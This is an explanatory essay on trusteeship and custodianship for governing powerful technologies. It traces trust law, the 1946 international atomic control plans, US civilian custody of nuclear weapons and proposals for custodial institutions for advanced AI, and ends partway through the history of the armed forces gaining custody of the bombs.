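# Holding technology in trust: stewardship and custodianship as ways to govern powerful technologies

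## What it means to hold a technology in trust

Holding a technology in trust means controlling it for the benefit of other people, or for a stated purpose, and accepting a duty not to treat it as one's own. Over the past century, people have proposed or set up such arrangements for insulin, atomic energy, the last stocks of smallpox virus, the central records of internet names and, most recently, advanced artificial intelligence. Supporters usually argue that the technology is too important or too dangerous for ordinary private ownership, and that regulating the owner from outside would not be enough. They disagree about who should hold it, and some critics think nobody should.

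The model for these proposals is the trust, a legal arrangement that English landowners were using by the late fourteenth century and that people now use for family savings, pensions and charities.

### The five parts of a trust

Suppose a dying woman gives £30,000 to an old friend, who agrees to spend it on her daughter's schooling. The money is the thing held, and the friend is the custodian. The daughter is the beneficiary, the person he holds the money for, and her schooling is the purpose. If he buys himself a car instead, the daughter (or an adult acting for her) can take him to court, which acts as the enforcer and can make him repay the money.

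Legally, the friend owns the money. He can put it in an account under his own name and sign the cheques, but he can't treat it as part of his own wealth. The legal historian Frederic Maitland explained in *Trust and Corporation* (1904) that a trustee's creditors cannot collect their debts from property he holds in trust, so the school fees are safe if the friend goes bankrupt. The friend's legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the daughter is called a fiduciary duty.

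Without a court, the friend might still pay for the school, because he promised or because the neighbours would find out, but nobody could make him. Many people and bodies that look after technologies are in roughly this position, so it helps to distinguish three terms. A custodian is any person or body that controls a technology and ought to use that control for the benefit of others. A custodian is a trustee if the law sets its duties and a court can enforce them, and a steward if its duty is moral or professional and may have no legal force.

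### When the thing held is a technology

A custodian of atomic energy or artificial intelligence has to hold some particular thing that gives control over the technology, because no one can hold the technology itself. These things differ greatly. Plutonium is a material that sits in one place and that inspectors can weigh. A patent is a legal right to stop others from making or selling an invention for a fixed number of years, though the invention itself is public knowledge. A virus stock is a few vials in a freezer, but a laboratory with one sample can grow more. The central records of internet names give control only as long as computers around the world keep consulting them.

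In AI, a custodian might hold the weights of a frontier model, the chips used to train and run it, or voting power in the company that owns both. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train it by having computers adjust a huge set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and a thief could copy the file without removing the original. Training a frontier model and running it for many users takes a great deal of computing power, which in practice means large numbers of specialised chips in data centres. These chips are bulky and need a lot of electricity.

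The other parts of the trust need adapting too. The beneficiaries of a powerful technology may be all the patients with a disease, everyone alive, or people not yet born. Trust law can handle some of this. Maitland noted that a beneficiary could sue even if she was unborn when the trust began. But if the beneficiaries are all of humanity, it is unclear who should complain on their behalf.

English lawyers met a small version of this problem in charity. Maitland, in *The Unincorporated Body*, a talk from about 1901 to 1903, imagined four instructions that a donor might give to trustees of land:

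- sell it and divide the money among the twelve poorest women of the parish;
- sell it and divide the money among the twelve women whom the trustees think most deserving;
- divide the rents every year among the twelve who are poorest at the time;
- divide the rents every year among the twelve whom the trustees then think most deserving.

Under the first instruction, twelve identifiable women each have a claim to a share, but under the last, no woman can say that any of the money is hers, because the trustees choose the recipients again each year. Between the first instruction and the last, the beneficiaries gradually give way to what Maitland calls "the accomplishment of a purpose".

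A purpose trust serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries, and its weak point is enforcement. English judges have generally refused to recognise one unless the purpose is charitable. ITPA's *The Beneficiary Principle under English law* gives the reason in the words of the judge William Grant: "There must be somebody in whose favour the court can decree performance." The Attorney General, a government law officer, can enforce charitable trusts, but no one has that role for private purposes. Courts have occasionally made exceptions, and Maitland cites an 1889 case in which a court upheld a trust for the upkeep of particular dogs and horses although no one could enforce it.

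Some places have since changed the rule by statute. Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, allows purpose trusts, and the AI company Anthropic has used one. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the trust as the company's outside lawyers, describe its design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees hold special shares that let them elect some of the directors. The trust's purpose is to develop advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and the company and groups of its long-standing stockholders can enforce it. The trust has all five parts, but the people it is meant to benefit are not among those who can enforce it.

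### Custody, ownership and regulation

Within the law, an owner can sell what she owns, lock it away, give it to a friend or destroy it, without owing anyone an explanation. A custodian may have the same powers but must use them for someone else's benefit. A sale that would be merely foolish for an owner can therefore be a breach of duty for a custodian.

A regulator also acts for the public, but it does not hold the technology. It can license, inspect, fine and forbid, while the owner decides what to pursue. A drug regulator, for example, can keep an unsafe medicine off the market, but it can't normally make a company develop a medicine it has decided to drop. That decision belongs to whoever holds the patent and the factory. People who favour custody over regulation tend to care about decisions of this kind, such as what to build, whom to supply and when to wait.

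In practice, custody can overlap with regulation and ownership. A government can regulate a custodian as it regulates anyone else. A public benefit corporation is a compromise between ownership and custody. It is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests, but its shareholders still expect a return and its directors may lawfully give them one.

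### Where the idea comes from

In fourteenth-century England a landowner could not leave land by will. It went to his heir, and younger sons and daughters got none of it. If the heir was a child, the feudal lord could take the profits for years. Maitland describes how a landowner could get around this by conveying the land to several friends, who would hold it "to his use" while he lived and pass it on as he wished after his death. He chose several because, when one died, the survivors carried on as owners, so there was no inheritance on which the lord could charge dues. John of Gaunt, a king's son, disposed of great estates in this way in 1399.

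The ordinary courts treated the friends as full owners and would do nothing if they cheated. By about 1400, disappointed families were going instead to the Chancellor, the king's chief minister, who could give relief in the king's name when ordinary justice failed. The Chancellor ordered the friends to do what conscience required, and his successors built up the body of law known as equity. By 1471 it was clear that a buyer who knew the land was in trust also had to honour the trust. Later judges extended this to a buyer who ought to have known.

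This reach beyond the original parties separates a trust from a contract. A contract between the landowner and his friends would have bound only them, and the daughters could not have sued to enforce it. The difference matters a good deal for a technology that may change hands many times, and so does an old exception. Someone who pays for the property in good faith, with no reason to suspect a trust, takes it free of the trust.

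American courts applied similar reasoning to governments. In 1869 the Illinois legislature granted a railroad company more than a thousand acres of the bed of Lake Michigan, including the whole outer harbour of Chicago. It repealed the grant in 1873, and the company fought the repeal. In *Illinois Central Railroad Company v. Illinois* (1892), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the repeal. It ruled that the state held the lake bed "in trust for the people of the State", so that they could sail, trade and fish, and did not own it in the way it owned land meant for sale. The state could grant parcels for wharves and docks that served those uses, or parcels whose loss did the public no real harm, but it could not give up control of an entire harbour, and it could revoke a grant that tried to do so.

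The grant barred the company from obstructing the harbour or impairing navigation, and it left the legislature free to regulate wharf charges. The judges thought these limits far too weak, because the company could still delay improvements indefinitely, build docks wherever it liked and lease them on its own terms. The distinction between holding a thing and regulating its holder decided who controlled one of the busiest ports in the country.

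The Encyclopedia of Chicago's *Petition to Illinois Central Railroad, 1891* (2005) credits the decision with establishing the public trust doctrine in the United States, the rule that a state holds certain resources for its people and cannot simply give them away. The judges admitted that they could cite no earlier case striking down such a grant, but argued that nobody had ever tried to hand a great harbour to a private company. The case is a limited precedent for technology because the state owned the lake bed from the start, while a medicine or an AI model usually belongs at first to whoever made it. A government that wants to hold one in trust therefore has to acquire it first.

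The third root is political. In his *Second Treatise* of 1689, the English philosopher John Locke called the power of a legislature a "fiduciary power", which the people hand over for their own good and may take back if the rulers abuse it. By 1904 such language was common. Maitland opened a newspaper as an experiment and at once found the British parliament described as "a trustee for the colony" of the Transvaal. He thought that people who wrote this way would admit that the trust was only a "moral" one, which no court could enforce. Under the definitions above, parliament was claiming to be a steward. Yet Maitland also warned that it is not always easy to tell a legal trust from a metaphor, since a statute declaring that the East India Company held its dominion in India in trust for the Crown had settled a real dispute. The colonial examples also show how readily rulers describe themselves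 as trustees for people who never chose them.

### Two theories of how custodians behave

Someone given a duty may not carry it out. Economists and management scholars have studied this mostly in companies, where managers run a business that belongs to shareholders, and have developed two rival accounts.

Agency theory starts from self-interest. Adam Smith had complained in 1776 that company directors, managing other people's money, would not watch over it as anxiously as their own. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, turned the complaint into a theory. In an agency relationship one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to do something on the principal's behalf and lets the agent make some of the decisions. If both are out for themselves, there is good reason to expect that the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. The damage has three components:

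*agency costs = monitoring costs + bonding costs + residual loss*

Monitoring costs are what the principal spends on watching and restraining the agent, including through audits, budgets, pay schemes and operating rules. Bonding costs are what the agent spends on guaranteeing good behaviour. The residual loss is the harm to the principal where the agent's choices still diverge from the principal's interests. In the school money example, suppose the girl's aunt pays an accountant £300 to check the books, the friend pays £100 for insurance against his own misconduct, and he still keeps the money at a convenient bank whose poor interest rate costs the fund £200. The agency costs total £600. The aunt could pay for a closer check, but past some point the extra checking would cost more than it saved.

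Jensen and Meckling thought the agency problem was general and found it in universities, cooperatives, unions and government bureaus, so a custodian with no shareholders has it too. Fama and Jensen (1983) proposed that many kinds of organisations, including nonprofits, limit it by separating the people who propose and carry out decisions from those who approve and monitor them. Under agency theory, a dangerous technology should have inspectors, outside audits and a second key-holder.

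Applying the theory to technology held in trust raises two difficulties. First, Jensen and Meckling measure residual loss in dollars and assume that people will tolerate some of it, whereas a single lapse with a virus stock might do more harm than anyone would accept. Second, someone has to do the monitoring. Shareholders have money at stake and votes to use, but when the beneficiaries are the whole public, each person has little reason to pay for monitoring.

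Stewardship theory starts from a different picture of people. On this account many managers identify with the organisation and its purpose, and get more satisfaction from serving it well than from taking what they can. Close supervision of such people wastes money and may insult them into caring less, so the better course is to choose them well and give them discretion. (The theory's name refers to a motive. A trustee in the legal sense may have it, and a steward with a purely moral duty may not.)

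The two theories disagree about whether one person should be both chief executive and chair of the board that supervises the chief executive. Agency theorists would separate the jobs, and stewardship theorists would combine them. Donaldson and Davis compared the two predictions using shareholder returns in *Stewardship Theory or Agency Theory* (1991). Their results failed to support agency theory and gave some support to stewardship theory. This evidence is modest, and it comes from companies whose purpose was to make money, so it doesn't show how people behave when keeping to a purpose means giving up money.

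In later versions of stewardship theory, managers are no longer all of one type, and their behaviour depends on their psychology and the organisation around them. This seems more plausible, but it makes it harder to decide how much discretion to give a custodian. A self-interested custodian can abuse discretion, while heavy monitoring may drive out a devoted one. Excessive monitoring is easier to correct than misplaced trust, because a board can relax needless controls but may not be able to recover a technology that a trusted custodian has sold.

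### The positions and the disputed questions

People who want custodians for a technology disagree about who the custodians should be. The main candidates are an international body, a national government, the scientists who understand the technology, private trustees under a legal duty, and the users and communities who live with the results. Some critics reject all of these. Democratic critics see them as forms of guardianship, which is rule by people who are thought to be specially qualified and whom the ruled cannot dismiss. Other critics would rather spread control of a technology widely than entrust it to any custodian.

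Much of the disagreement is over three questions, each about a different part of the trust. The first is about the thing held, and whether anyone can keep the technology in a few hands when others may copy, steal or reinvent it. The second is about the custodians and their purpose, and whether they keep to it under pressure, especially when doing so costs them money. The third is about the enforcer, and who can choose and remove the custodians.

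## The case for an international custodian

An international custodian would hold a technology on behalf of all countries, so that no single government owned it. The fullest case for one dates from early 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs and some of its officials were seriously considering giving them up.

If one country owns the only plants that can make atomic bombs, its neighbours can't be sure its intentions are peaceful, even if they are. They can rely on its goodwill or secretly build their own plants, and a cautious government will build them. The first country then has reason to fear its neighbours. All these governments end up with bombs and good reason to worry about a surprise attack, even though none of them wants a war. A promise not to make bombs helps little if each country keeps its plants, because much of the work of producing nuclear fuel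 is also work towards a bomb. If an international body owns the plants instead, no government has to guess what another country intends to do with them. That body could also develop and share the peaceful uses, which a ban on the whole technology would prevent.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal plan

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study the control of atomic energy. The committee appointed five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency. The others were Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and three executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies. After seven weeks of study, the consultants proposed a plan, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard,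 Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946).

The consultants first tried to design an inspection system. Countries would keep their own nuclear plants and promise not to make bombs, and international inspectors would check that they kept the promise. The group unanimously concluded that this would fail.

Some of the reasons were technical. A uranium mine looks the same whether its owner wants electricity or bombs, so inspectors would have to determine the owner's intentions. They would have to follow the material through every stage from ore to weapon, and understand each process as well as the people running it. The science was also changing quickly. Inspectors would not know how to look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of, and a government planning to cheat would hide its discoveries.

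The consultants thought the human difficulties were worse. They cited an estimate that guarding a single diffusion plant, a type of factory that makes bomb-grade uranium, would take 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to check people as well as meters, keep track of where scientists worked and look into industrial secrets, which Americans would probably resent as much as anyone. Good scientists would not want the job, and the consultants thought it might attract the sort of man who had joined the Prohibition squads. Every inspection would also imply that the host country might be lying, and sooner or later somebody would bribe or threaten an inspector, or be accused of it.

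The alternative depended on controlling uranium. According to Barnard and colleagues, nobody could make atomic explosives without it. Thorium, a similar metal, could help only someone who already had a good deal of uranium. Rich deposits of both metals occurred only in special geological conditions, so a body that controlled the mines would control the first step in making any atomic bomb.

The consultants called an activity dangerous if it went a long way towards solving one of three problems: getting the raw material, turning it into bomb material, or making the weapon. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would have a monopoly on these activities. Countries and companies could do the rest, mostly under its licence.

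| The authority would own and run | Countries and companies could run |
|---|---|
| Uranium mines and refineries, and thorium where necessary | Medical and scientific work with radioactive tracers |
| Plants that enrich uranium | Small research reactors |
| Reactors that make plutonium, and plants that extract it | Small reactors that make radioactive materials for industry and medicine |
| Research on atomic explosives | Power reactors using fuel treated to make it unsuitable for bombs |

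This division would make cheating much easier to recognise. If countries may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine has to work out what the uranium is for. If only the authority may mine it, any other mine is illegal, whatever its owner says. The consultants called such a mine a "red light". A secret programme might hide one site, but they thought the whole chain from mine to bomb was too large to conceal.

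Ownership would also help the authority oversee licensed activities. It would lease fuel for a country's reactors but keep the title, and the lease would give its staff a right to enter. They would often come as engineers offering advice, and the consultants expected them to learn more than policemen would. If the authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to an international court, which could ask the government to admit the authority's staff. The authority would also do its own research, including on explosives, so that nobody could get far ahead of it. As the science changed, it would redraw the line between dangerous and safe activities.

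The consultants' proposal went much further than regulation. They wanted a public body to hold the dangerous part of the technology, because they did not think anyone could adequately supervise countries that held it. The judges in the Chicago harbour case had reasoned similarly about a private company, objecting to its control even though the legislature could still regulate its charges.

A country might still seize the authority's property on its own soil. Barnard and colleagues admitted that a United Nations guard could be little more than a token against a national army. They proposed spreading the mines, plants and stockpiles among countries according to a plan written into the authority's charter. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would have similar plants on theirs and could respond. The authority would also keep stocks of bomb material small and choose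 designs that were hard to convert. The consultants wanted these measures to give other countries plenty of warning of a bomb and deny the seizing country a decisive lead, but did not expect them to make a bomb impossible.

The plan had a serious technical weakness. The consultants hoped to "denature" nuclear fuel by mixing in another form of the same element, so that it would still run a reactor but would not explode. They knew a skilled government could reverse the process, but thought it would need large installations and two or three years to turn one power reactor's fuel into a few bombs. Soon after the plan was published, General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, called leading scientists together to consider how much safety denaturing gave, according to a Department of State press notice, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). *International Control of Powerful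 Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which draws mainly on the work of historians, concludes that the plan relied on a speculative fix that later experience has not supported. Without denaturing, large power reactors count as dangerous by the consultants' own test. The consultants had expected to leave about half of all atomic power to countries and companies, so the authority would have had to run far more of the industry than they wanted.

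The consultants, who called their work "a place to begin", also left much of the authority's constitution unwritten. The Security Council, the United Nations body responsible for peace, might oversee the authority roughly as congressional committees oversee American agencies. But the consultants did not settle how the authority would pay for the mines it took over, which mines it would work, or who would approve changes to the list of dangerous activities.

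### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's answer

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), which he delivered as a speech on 14 June 1946, kept the authority, its monopoly on dangerous activities and the spreading of plants among countries. Its main addition was that countries would agree in advance on penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb, separating bomb material or seizing one of the authority's plants.

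Under the United Nations Charter, the Security Council could punish a country only if all five great powers agreed, so the Soviet Union or the United States could veto any action against itself. Baruch wanted to remove the veto for atomic offences. He argued a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, leaving little time for debate.

Baruch's critics, among them Acheson, thought the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by going to war, regardless of any vote at the UN. Zaidi and Dafoe agree, and suggest that Baruch had made so much of the issue in public that he could no longer compromise on it. The dispute exposes a weakness in the idea of an international custodian. A court can make a dishonest trustee repay the school fees because the state enforces its orders, but an international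 authority would have to rely on the countries it is supposed to restrain to enforce its decisions.

Baruch also reduced the authority's control over raw materials. The consultants wanted it to own or lease the mines and work them itself. Baruch proposed giving it "dominion" over uranium, in a form that would vary by deposit, while interfering as little as possible with existing businesses. On Zaidi and Dafoe's reading, this moved mining and refining towards private industry. It also weakened the best feature of the original plan, because a private mine would no longer be a warning sign in itself.

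Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a plan that had no custodian. Gromyko (1946), in *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons*, proposed a treaty committing countries never to make or use atomic weapons and to destroy existing ones within three months. Each country would punish violations under its own laws. The Security Council would supervise two committees, one on exchanging scientific information and one on compliance, and the veto would stay. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko told a closed meeting at the end of July that the Council could also impose sanctions, but that the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection. He thought that only cooperation among countries could guarantee control. The American consultants had also concluded that inspecting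 national plants would not be enough, but they argued that countries should therefore give up the plants.

### Who goes first

The talks failed largely over the order of the steps. According to OSTI's *international control*, a history page from the US energy department, Gromyko wanted the ban in force before countries considered how to make sure that everyone obeyed it. Baruch wanted the controls working before the United States stopped making bombs.

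The United States and the Soviet Union each had reason to fear giving up its advantage first, because it would then have to trust the other to continue. If the controls came first, foreign geologists would survey the Soviet Union and report where its uranium and its plants were. The United States could then abandon the agreement, still holding its bombs and now with a list of targets. If the United States destroyed its bombs first, the Soviet Union could turn the inspectors away, carry on with its own secret programme and become the only country with the bomb.

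The usual remedy is to divide the exchange into small steps, so that neither side risks much at once. This was difficult in 1946 because the two sides were giving up different things. The United States had bombs and factories, while the Soviet Union had little except secrecy, and a secret cannot be taken back once it is revealed. Zaidi and Dafoe quote a complaint about the Baruch plan from Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce. He wrote that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

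The problem was already present in the original plan, though Baruch usually gets the blame for it. Barnard and colleagues insisted that control of raw materials come first, and they set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. They reassured American readers that the country would still be in a favourable position if the arrangement collapsed partway through, which a Soviet reader would have found much less reassuring. The consultants thought that the order of most of the other steps would affect whether countries accepted the plan, but not whether it would work once they had. This let them finish a coherent design in seven weeks, but it postponed the question on which agreement depended.

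On 30 December 1946 the commission approved the American principles by ten votes to none, according to a US government chronology published by ICAAD. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet consent the vote had no practical effect. According to news reports in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, Gromyko renewed his call for an early ban that day, while the majority made the ban part of a general treaty on control.

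### Whether agreement was ever possible

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had more than enough causes, and that better negotiators would probably not have prevented it. They think the consultants sincerely believed in their plan. Baruch was at best weakly committed and seems to have preferred no deal to a substantial concession. Truman was interested early in 1946 but lost interest by mid-year, as relations with the Soviet Union worsened. From then on, both governments negotiated mainly for propaganda.

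Stalin had been fully committed to building a bomb since August 1945 and opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. The documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Zaidi and Dafoe quote Gromyko as saying, forty years later, that he had no doubt Stalin would have insisted on a Soviet bomb. This is strong testimony, though Gromyko was looking back on a negotiation he had helped to defeat. Historians have also written much less about Soviet policy than about American policy, so confident statements about what Stalin would have accepted have less research behind them.

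Secrecy made things worse on the American side, because few people knew what they were bargaining with. In January 1946 one group of military planners assumed that the air force had 196 atomic bombs, when the whole country had about seven. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, but it tested one in August 1949. His confidence rested partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, so most people who heard the estimate could not examine the reasons for it. Officials who expected a long monopoly saw little need to trade it away.

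Historians disagree about whether the Baruch plan was a real offer. Some think it was, and that Baruch toughened its terms out of vanity, caution and sympathy for business. Shane Maddock has called it an "obvious propaganda ploy". Historians also dispute how far the discovery of Soviet spies changed American policy, and whether Franklin Roosevelt would have acted differently had he lived. Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. Zaidi and Dafoe list other changes that might have made a deal possible, including rough equality in arms between the United States and the Soviet Union, but they consider all of them unlikely.

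The episode is therefore good evidence that rivals find it hard to create an international custodian once one of them has the weapon and the other is building it. It is weak evidence of how a custodian would have behaved, since none ever existed. The consultants were right about what would happen without one. They had warned that the American monopoly would end within five to twenty years, and it ended in less than four. The world had fewer than twenty atomic bombs in 1947 and more than ten thousand by 1959.

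### What survived in nuclear law

The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, is much weaker than the authority proposed in 1946. Its statute allows it to hold nuclear material, and President Eisenhower had suggested in 1953 that it keep a bank of uranium contributed by governments. In practice, it mainly promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and checks that countries do not divert civilian material to weapons. Governments and companies own the plants, so the agency does roughly the job that the consultants thought could not provide security by itself. Iraq's secret enrichment programme gave their argument some support. Iraq ran it during the 1980s while agency inspectors regularly visited the sites the country had declared, and its full extent became known only after the 1991 Gulf War.

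The agency is a true custodian of one small stock. Since 2019 it has owned a reserve of up to ninety tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which it can sell to a member country that has lost its normal supply for political reasons. The uranium is reactor fuel and cannot be used in a bomb without further enrichment.

Euratom, the European atomic energy community, looks closer to the 1946 plan. Its 1957 founding treaty makes "special fissile materials", chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, the property of the Community. Formally, an international body owns the fuel in a French or Spanish power station.

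The next article of the treaty leaves the Community with few of an owner's usual rights. Whoever has lawfully acquired the material has an unlimited right to use and consume it, subject to the treaty's safeguards, so the power company chooses the fuel, pays for it and burns it. The Community does not own material set aside for defence, so it has never owned the plutonium in French warheads. When Britain left Euratom, title to the civilian material in Britain passed to those who already had the right to use it, and none of the material had to be moved.

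Euratom has real powers, but they come mostly from other parts of the treaty. Its Supply Agency has the exclusive right to conclude contracts for nuclear material, and its inspectors check the accounts and the stocks. For a serious breach, the European Commission can put a company under outside management for up to four months or take the material away. A regulator could have most of these powers without owning anything. Under Euratom, title to the material is international, but the companies get the benefit and make most of the decisions that an ordinary trustee would make. Anyone proposing international ownership of another technology therefore needs to specify who decides how to use it.

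### Proposals for artificial intelligence

Several people have proposed a similar custodian for advanced AI. In the *Financial Times* in April 2023, the investor Ian Hogarth, who later chaired the British government's AI taskforce, suggested an "island", a single highly secure facility where researchers trying to build AI far more capable than people would have to work. Trying to build it elsewhere would be illegal, and companies could sell a system only after the researchers had shown it to be safe.

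*Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes an international consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Member countries would support it jointly, ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits. As in 1946, the monopoly would simplify enforcement, because any large project outside the consortium would be unlawful whatever its purpose. Instead of mines, inspectors would have to look for chips and data centres. Private companies already own most of these, whereas they had almost no independent part in the early atomic industry.

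William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar took a different model in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Intelsat was an organisation that the United States and its partners set up in 1964 to run a worldwide network of communications satellites. Its rules answered the questions that the atomic consultants had left open:

- **Ownership.** The members owned the satellites jointly, in proportion to what each had invested.
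- **Voting.** Votes followed investment. The American member began with 61 percent, but on important matters it also needed the support of partners holding a further 12.5 percent. Under permanent rules that took effect in 1973, no member could cast more than 40 percent of the votes.
- **Entry.** Any country in the International Telecommunication Union could join if it paid its share.

An AI project on these lines would give the leading country most of the control at first and reduce its share later. Votes would depend on how much money each country contributed, so the poorest countries would have few, and the project would be a custodian for its members more than for humanity.

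The United Nations has discussed much weaker institutions. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of forty experts to assess the evidence on AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is planned to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with non-military uses. The panel advises and the dialogue is a forum for governments and others, so neither can own a model, license a laboratory or inspect a data centre.

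The obvious objection to all these proposals is that the leading country will not give up its lead. A lead in a powerful technology brings military strength, money and influence, and these are clearer to the country that holds it than the benefits of a treaty that rivals might break. American officials reasoned this way in 1946, when the United States was far ahead and had recently helped found the United Nations. A government that feels less secure or less generous will be harder to persuade.

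The consultants replied that the United States would lose its atomic monopoly whatever it did, and could only choose what replaced it. It could wait for an arms race, or use its lead while it lasted to obtain an arrangement that would protect it afterwards. This is a good argument if the leading country believes that rivals will soon catch up, but in 1946 many of the people who mattered did not.

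A leading country gives up less under the Intelsat model, because it keeps the largest vote and gains partners who help to pay and have less reason to build a competitor. It seems more likely to accept these terms than those of 1946. But the terms appeal mainly to countries friendly to it. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and in 1971 founded a rival network, Intersputnik, with eight allied countries. Two satellite networks could coexist without much danger, but two rival AI projects would be in the race that an international custodian is meant to prevent.

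## The case for government custody

People who favour government custody think that only a state has the force, money and public mandate to hold a dangerous technology. A single government can also act at once, whereas an international custodian can't start work until rival countries agree to create it.

Force matters because a foreign intelligence service may try to steal the technology. A company can lock its doors and check its employees' references, but it can't lawfully tap a spy's telephone, arrest him or surround a laboratory with soldiers. And even if a company guarded its own plutonium perfectly, a competitor could make more, and only a government could forbid that.

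A government can also pay for things that may never earn a profit. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, cost about $2 billion, and no investor could have known whether the bomb would work. The ability to absorb losses still matters once the technology exists. A company that has borrowed heavily to build something dangerous has to sell it or risk bankruptcy, while a government can keep it locked away and cover the loss with taxes.

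The argument from mandate is that somebody has to decide how much danger the public should bear, and voters can at least dismiss a government that decides badly. A government can also bind its country by treaty. Truman could offer the Baruch plan to other countries because his government, not a manufacturer, held the bombs.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the US Congress set up a commission of five full-time civilians. The commission owned the country's fissile material (plutonium and enriched uranium) and the plants that made it, and had custody of the bombs, which the Army handed over in the last weeks of 1946. Private companies could not own the material or patent atomic weapons. The commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, had led the consultants behind the international plan, and now ran a national monopoly similar to the one they had wanted for the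 United Nations.

Congress had considered a different bill, which would have let serving officers sit on the governing board and run the agency day to day, but it chose civilians instead. The Defense Department's own account, *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense [Atomic Energy], 1978), gives the reasons. Supporters of civilian control expected scientists to cooperate more willingly with civilians and thought the arrangement would look better abroad. They also believed that such a weapon belonged with civilians who answered directly to the president.

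The armed forces got a liaison committee to watch over their interests. According to Wainstein's *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning*, an official study from 1975, the committee could monitor the commission without belonging to it. The act also let the president order the commission to deliver weapons or material to the armed forces whenever he thought national defence required it, and this clause later decided the dispute.

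At first there was little to deliver. In April 1947 Lilienthal's commission gave Truman a written report on the stockpile that left the number of bombs blank, and Lilienthal told him the figure aloud. Truman was shocked to learn that there were about thirteen bombs, none of them assembled, and that the country had no competent teams to assemble them.

### Truman's refusal in 1948

The military wanted custody so that it could use the bombs quickly. General George Kenney, the first head of Strategic Air Command, which would have dropped the bombs, warned that getting a single armed bomber into the air could take up to five days. Officers also argued that men could not rely on a weapon in battle if they had never handled or repaired it. They disliked sharing control with a civilian agency, because in an emergency each side might leave an essential job to the other.

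Norris Bradbury, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, replied that the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to look after. His staff inspected and tested the bombs as well as storing them, and used what they learned to improve the designs. The two sides met in New Mexico in May 1948. Donald Carpenter, an arms company executive who chaired the liaison committee, thought he saw a compromise in which the military would hold the bombs and give scientists access to them. Lilienthal refused, conceding only that the commission could not keep custody of weapons at bases overseas.

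On 24 June the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin. Truman sent bombers to Britain and West Germany, but the atomic bombs stayed in the United States. On 21 July the Secretary of Defense, James Forrestal, formally asked him to transfer the stockpile. Truman refused, and three days later he said publicly that custody of atomic weapons was "the proper function of the civil authorities". In a letter to Forrestal he cited public policy, the close connection between custody and research, the efficiency of the existing system and the state of the world.

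Truman therefore kept the bombs in civilian hands during the most serious crisis since the war. The decision was easier than it would have been ten years later, because the country then had only 56 bombs and specialists needed a day or more to assemble each one. Forrestal also came away thinking Truman might reconsider after the November election.

### How the armed forces got the bombs

In early atomic bombs, the casing held the explosives and electronics, and a removable capsule held the fissile material. A president could therefore give the armed forces one part and leave the other with the commission, and the transfer began this way.

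| Date | What the armed forces received | What the commission kept |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1950 | Bombs without their capsules, for Britain, Guam and an aircraft carrier | All the capsules |
| June 1951 | A small number of capsules, sent to Guam | The other capsules |
| June 1953 | More capsules, enough for about half of the casings in military hands | The remaining capsules |
| 1955 | Some thermonuclear weapons | Custody of weapons above 600 kilotons, even at military bases |
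| February 1959 | All weapons already sent out to military units, about 82 percent of the stockpile | A reserve at storage sites |
| March 1967 | All remaining finished weapons | No finished weapons |

The Korean War prompted the first transfers. The growth of the stockpile, from 13 weapons in 1947 to 12,305 in 1959, and the arrival of missiles led to later ones. A civilian official could not sensibly keep custody of a warhead fitted to a submarine missile when a president might have only minutes to decide whether to launch it.

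The commission had lost most of its practical control long before it lost custody, and at least one of its members thought its custody was "an empty concept". It could not have run its storage sites without military staff. By 1950 the Baker site had about 500 of them and eleven people from the commission. In the spring of 1951 the chairman, Gordon Dean, found out that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had asked Truman for some nuclear capsules. Dean telephoned the White House, but by the time Truman invited him in, on 6 April, the president had already decided to approve the request.

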